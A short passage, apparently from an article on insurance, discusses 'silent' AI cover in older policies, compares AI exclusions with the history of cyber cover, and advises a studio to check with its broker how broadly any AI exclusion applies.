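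Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover it, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Fenwick compares this with cyber risk, which insurers first covered by accident, then excluded, and later covered under separate policies. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, an industry newsletter, predicts that cover for AI liability will likewise move into cyber, technology errors and omissions, and standalone AI policies. McMullin thinks some insurers may keep covering the risk and charge more for it.

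When the studio next renews its insurance, it should ask its broker whether any AI exclusion applies only to AI that the studio itself uses. An exclusion limited in that way would remove very little cover from a business that doesn't use AI. Under a broader exclusion, the studio could lose cover because of software that a member installed at home.
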